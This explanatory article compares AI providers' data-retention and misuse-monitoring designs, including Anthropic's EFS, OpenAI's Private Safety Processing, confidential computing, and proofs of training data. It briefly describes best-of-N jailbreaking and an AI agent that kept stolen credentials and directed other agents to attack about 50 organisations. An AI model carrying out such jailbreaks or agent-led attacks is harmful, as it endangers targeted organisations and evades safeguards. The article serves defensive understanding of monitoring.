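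A labelling error could still defeat ZDR, because the provider applies it to particular accounts. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access to several developers' models through its Bedrock platform, offers a sensible safeguard. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer can set its account to "none", and Bedrock will then refuse any request to a model that requires storage. An administrator can also stop everyone in the organisation from choosing another setting. If an employee then sent a contract to such a model by mistake, Bedrock would return an error message instead of storing the contract.

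### The dispute over storage in 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all prompts and answers for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even for customers with zero data retention. Those customers had to turn storage on or keep using older models. Nothing changed for other business customers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A system that checks each request and then deletes it may never detect the pattern. Anthropic said that its staff could not read the stored conversations by default, that a few approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log recorded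 each access.

The rule caused particular trouble on Bedrock, which many companies had chosen because their text never reached the model's developer. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers now had to let AWS send prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people might review them. The setting went live with the models, without advance notice to customers' security teams. Security researcher Chris Farris argued that it removed Bedrock's main advantage. Three days after the launch, AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request because of a US export control directive, though Fable 5 later returned.

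AWS now stores the text itself, uses its own staff for any human review, and does not share the text with the model's developer. The old data-sharing setting still exists, but AWS says it no longer causes text to be shared.

The ARC Prize Foundation refused to accept data storage because it tests AI models' reasoning with private questions, which would lose their value if a developer trained on them. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article also reports that Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

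On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI accepted Anthropic's basic argument about misuse. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Neither question may look alarming alone, but together they might reveal a cyberattack.

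Anthropic wanted to hold enough text to investigate suspected misuse itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the text and the provider to receive only an alert. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia drew this distinction in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, and considered OpenAI's design feasible but hard to verify.

Within two weeks, Anthropic adopted most of OpenAI's position. On September 1 it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which also lets customers store the text themselves, and it restored ZDR for eligible customers until EFS was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this interim arrangement to customers' internal business applications, with some exceptions for products built on Claude, and Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement. On Bedrock, the interim period runs to December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock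 abuse detection*.

EFS is now in public beta, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23 in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. It works with Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, and support for Microsoft's is due to follow. Customers without EFS or the interim arrangement must still accept 30-day storage for these models, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. A small manufacturer that never qualified for ZDR has therefore gained little from the dispute.

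The status of OpenAI's system is harder to establish. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its developer guide now has a section on "ZDR with Private Safety Processing", but it is unclear whether the white paper has appeared.

### How the two monitoring systems work

Suppose the manufacturer has EFS and an employee asks Claude to summarise the supply contract. The text goes to the provider's servers, where the model writes the summary, so the provider must hold the text at least briefly. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system then moves the prompt and answer to storage in the manufacturer's own cloud account, and that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

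Customers can encrypt the stored text with their own keys. In most such systems, the key stays in a separate service, and the customer gives the monitoring software permission to use it. The customer can see each use in a log and withdraw the permission. This stops people at the provider from opening the files directly, but the monitoring software still has to decrypt the text to read it.

The software examines a rolling window of conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen login details. Pogorelec describes an operation from an Anthropic threat report in which an AI agent kept stolen credentials between sessions and assigned parts of an attack on roughly 50 organisations to other agents. Checking each request separately could easily have missed the operation.

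If the software finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case" for the manufacturer's security team. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look those up in its own storage. OpenAI's system gives the customer a full alert and sends OpenAI only the category and severity.

| Question | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the text stored? | On infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing encrypted storage on its own servers | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
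| Who holds the keys? | The customer, including for storage on OpenAI's servers | The customer, if it turns this option on |
| What does automated review read? | Prompts and answers across related interactions | A rolling window of prompts and answers |
| What reaches the lab? | The alert's category and severity | Flags go to the customer. Anthropic has not fully specified what it receives itself |
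| Who investigates? | The customer, which can share text with OpenAI to appeal | The customer's security team |
| What exceptions remain? | OpenAI stores images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material and has staff review them | Anthropic's ZDR terms allow storage for legal reasons and to combat misuse. On Bedrock, AWS may store and review possible child abuse material |

If a classifier wrongly flagged the supply contract, OpenAI's staff could no longer read the prices. They would learn only the alert's type and severity. OpenAI could still act against the account, and the manufacturer would have to decide whether to reveal the contract in order to appeal.

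EFS also comes with a wider promise than the standard training exclusion. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use the stored text to train models or classifiers. This wording is an improvement because contracts often leave it unclear whether a provider may train small safety classifiers on customers' text.

Customers still need to check which protections they have turned on. Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options. A manufacturer that turned on only customer-owned storage and assumed it had all three might leave Anthropic's staff able to review flagged conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and keeps the data in its own environment, so the customer has to trust that company's staff and software as well.

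Unlike the original form of ZDR, both systems create a collection of sensitive conversations, even if the customer owns it. Hackers could target the collection, and the manufacturer's opponents in a lawsuit could demand it. The DeepLearning.AI article notes that neither AI company has explained whether a court order in a case against the company could also cover these logs, as the judge's order in The New York Times's lawsuit covered OpenAI's.

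### The text is still readable

Neither monitoring system prevents the provider from reading the contract while the model is summarising it. The text is then in the memory of computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls. A program on those computers could write a second copy to another disk, and the manufacturer's storage logs would show nothing unusual. The monitoring software could also make a copy when it reads the stored text. The access log would record that the software had opened the file, which it is supposed to do.

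A company's promise that its "personnel" can't see the text doesn't rule out access by its software. For the training exclusion, software access matters more than employee access, because a training pipeline can process millions of conversations without any employee reading one. The DeepLearning.AI article makes a similar point and adds that neither lab had published an independent audit of its design at the time.

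These designs still make a breach less likely, because a mistake is more likely to misdirect an existing log than to create a secret copy. They offer considerable reassurance to a customer who mainly fears accidents, but one who fears deliberate deception needs some way to find out which programs are running on the provider's computers.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing uses special hardware to separate a program from the company that operates the computer. The processor runs the program in a protected area and encrypts that area's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Even an administrator with full control of the operating system should see only scrambled data.

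The customer also needs to know that the protected program is the right one, and remote attestation provides a way to check. When the machine starts, its hardware calculates a "measurement", a short code derived from the software it has loaded. Changing one character of the program would produce a completely different measurement. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key, and the customer's device checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a program experts have examined. If they match, the device encrypts its request so that only a machine running that program can read it.

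Apple has used this approach on a large scale since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's security article *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes the system, whose servers are designed around Apple's own chips. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and they delete each request after answering it. They also discard the encryption key for their working storage at every restart, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

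Apple adds the measurement of every version of the server software to a public log, and it can't remove entries without being noticed. A user's iPhone won't send data to a server whose measurement is missing from the log. An outside company relays the request, so Apple's servers don't receive the user's internet address and staff can't easily direct one person's requests to a compromised machine.

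Outsiders can inspect the software. Apple promised to release each version within 90 days of logging it. It also provides tools for running the software on a Mac, has published the source code for some components, and pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws researchers report.

If the manufacturer's AI provider used such a system, it would find it much harder to secretly copy supply contracts. A version of the software that sent prompts to a training dataset would have a different measurement. The provider would have to put that version in the public log, where researchers could examine it, or customers' devices would refuse to connect. This evidence is far stronger than a denial because a dishonest provider could not easily produce it.

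### What attestation can't settle

An attestation report identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. Someone has to read the code to check that, and most of Apple's server code is public only in the form that machines run, which is slow and hard to analyse. A carefully disguised flaw could go unnoticed for months. The 90-day limit also means that researchers may not see a version until after Apple has used it.

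Attestation also requires trust in whoever makes the hardware. Apple designs the chips, controls their signing keys and writes the software they measure, so in principle it could build servers that produce false reports. To reduce that risk, Apple says it photographs and checks the components before sealing each server, with an outside observer monitoring the process. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine its similar system, Private AI Compute. NCC Group concluded in 2025 that Google had done a good job of limiting the exposure of users' data, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it.

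Physical attacks are another problem. In *TEE.fail* (2025), university researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's memory and its processor. They used it to extract secret keys from Intel processors and forge attestation reports, and they also broke protections on AMD processors. With the forged reports, they could undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips. They did not test Apple's hardware. The attack needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and chipmakers generally don't promise protection against it. A remote hacker would struggle to meet those conditions, but a provider that runs its own data centre already meets both.

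The practical difficulties are smaller but still important. An AI lab may change its server software several times a week, and each version needs a new measurement and, ideally, a new inspection. Labs also regard parts of this software as trade secrets. In a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that attestation and related tools can provide stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

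Attestation could fill the main gap in OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring systems. If the monitoring software ran in a protected area and published its measurement, customers could confirm that it sent out only an alert's category and severity. OpenAI's August announcement and Anthropic's September one both describe automated review, but neither promises such a check, so a customer negotiating for either system should ask for one.

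### Proof of training data

Attestation checks what happens to a prompt when it arrives, while another approach checks what data went into the finished model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed "proof of training data", a way for a developer to convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model.

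The developer first records the training run by saving the data in the order it was used, the training code, and regular copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. It also publishes a cryptographic commitment to these records, a short code that reveals nothing about their contents but would no longer match if the developer altered them. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the protocol also fixes how these are made. Otherwise the developer might try different choices until it found a false history that fitted the model.

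The verifier reruns some of the training segments between checkpoints and checks that each produces nearly the same weights as the developer's next checkpoint.

Repeating the training takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues added a test that takes less. Models tend to predict a text better just after training on it and then partly forget it. The verifier can take examples that the developer says it used and measure how well the model predicts them at successive checkpoints. If the predictions don't improve just after the claimed training, the developer may have lied about using those examples. The researchers tried their methods on small language models, including a version of GPT-2, and caught all the attacks known from earlier work on such proofs.

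#### Can it show that data was left out?

Checking the training exclusion requires the opposite result, evidence that the provider did not train on the manufacturer's contract. The provider could have used a dataset that it left off its list, and measuring the loss on listed examples won't reveal that dataset. Repeating a segment of the training might, but only if the verifier picks the right segment and the additional data changed the weights noticeably.

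Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the provider secretly used business conversations in one of them. A verifier who repeats 50 random segments spends about 5% of the original computing cost and has a 5% chance of including that segment. To match the 60% detection rate in the earlier audit example, the verifier would have to repeat 600 segments. That would cost $300 million for a run that cost $500 million, but only $60,000 for a fine-tuning run that cost $100,000. Business conversations are probably most useful in fine-tuning, so a verifier could concentrate on those runs and might even repeat them in full.

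Small additions to the training data are hard to notice if repeating the training never gives exactly the same weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), by Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh, describes a method in which the developer trains with extra numerical precision and records certain rounding decisions for the verifier to copy. They reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, using models with up to 117 million weights. When training can be reproduced exactly, even one hidden conversation should cause a mismatch if the verifier repeats the segment of training that included it. Doing the same for a leading model, which may train on thousands of chips at once, would be a much larger task.

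A verifier could also use the checkpoints to test the manufacturer's claim more directly, by measuring the model's loss on its supply contract at each one and looking for a sudden drop followed by gradual forgetting. This should work better than testing only the finished model, which may have forgotten most of what it learned from a single contract. The verifier could run the same measurements on similar contracts that the provider never received, to see how often such a drop happens by chance.

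Even if the developer could prove exactly which dataset it used, the verifier would still need a way to search it. If the developer had committed to a sorted list of fingerprints, one for each document, it could show that the contract's fingerprint was absent by revealing the two entries on either side of where it would be. But a reworded version of the contract would have a different fingerprint, so the verifier would also have to examine how the developer created its synthetic data.

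Choi and colleagues' protocol requires the verifier to see the training data, which labs guard closely. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this by showing mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data used. Kasra Abbaszadeh, Christodoulos Pappas and colleagues presented such a system, Kaizen, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). A verifier could check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Leading language models are many thousands of times larger, so the method would have to become far more efficient before a lab could use it for them.

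The verifier must also confirm that the model in the proof is the one customers use. Attestation could help, because a server could include the weights in its measurement. The verifier would then know that the weights used to answer the manufacturer's questions were the final weights from the recorded training run. It would still know nothing about models the provider had trained but not declared. No leading lab is publicly known to offer its business customers such a proof.

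### Running a model in-house

A business can also avoid relying on a developer's promise by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines, so the developer never receives the prompts. If a manufacturer uses such a model to review a supply contract on a computer disconnected from the internet, no mistake or lie by the developer can put the contract into a training dataset. The manufacturer can check with its own network equipment that the computer is sending nothing out, without asking anyone for a report.

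Forlini reports that more companies are considering running models in-house, under the name "sovereign AI", partly because security experts suspect that labs can learn about customers in subtler ways than by training on their text. An in-house model addresses that concern too, because the lab receives no usage metadata.

The manufacturer would have to do much of the provider's work in return. Rob Gregory, the chief information security officer at the consultancy Optiv, described this to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility". A model with one trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. It would need at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus more memory for the conversations. A small desktop computer can run small models but not the most advanced ones. The manufacturer would also need staff to install updates, control access and watch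 for misuse.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and Forlini notes that companies using them may lose some ability in areas such as coding and financial analysis. An open model may be good enough for summarising supply contracts. But employees who disagree may paste the contracts into personal chatbot accounts, where the provider may train on them by default. A company that switches to a weaker in-house model could then have less protection than it had under an ordinary business plan.

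Renting a server for an open-weight model is a common compromise. The AI lab is no longer involved, but the cloud company has physical control of the machine, so the manufacturer would again depend on a contract or on confidential computing. In either case, the manufacturer also has to trust the software that runs the model, some of which may send usage reports to its makers unless an administrator turns them off. A firewall that blocks outgoing connections is a cheap and effective precaution.

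The table compares the designs against the four promises that customers often confuse.

| Design | Training | Storage | Staff access | Learning in other ways | What the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR | Removes the log that an accident would draw on | None after the answer, with exceptions | Little left to read | Provider keeps usage metadata and may keep safety results | That no software copies the text during processing |
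| Private Safety Processing | Forbidden without an opt-in; the customer controls access to stored text | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | Blocked, except for suspected child abuse images | OpenAI receives alert categories and severity | OpenAI's model servers and monitoring software |
| EFS | Forbidden for models and classifiers | In the customer's cloud, if chosen | Blocked, if the customer chooses fully automated review | Anthropic has not fully specified what signals it receives | The model servers and monitoring software of Anthropic or the cloud company |
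| Confidential computing with attestation | Blocked if the inspected software can't export text | The inspected software determines it | Blocked, apart from flaws and physical attacks | Traffic volumes and timings may remain visible | The hardware maker, the code's inspectors and the data centre's physical security |
| Proof of training data | Can reveal hidden data in the runs a verifier repeats | No effect | No effect | No effect | That the developer declared every model, and that the search catches rewritten text |
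| Open-weight model in-house | The lab never receives the text | The customer decides | Only the customer's own staff | The lab receives nothing | The customer's own security and the software it installs |
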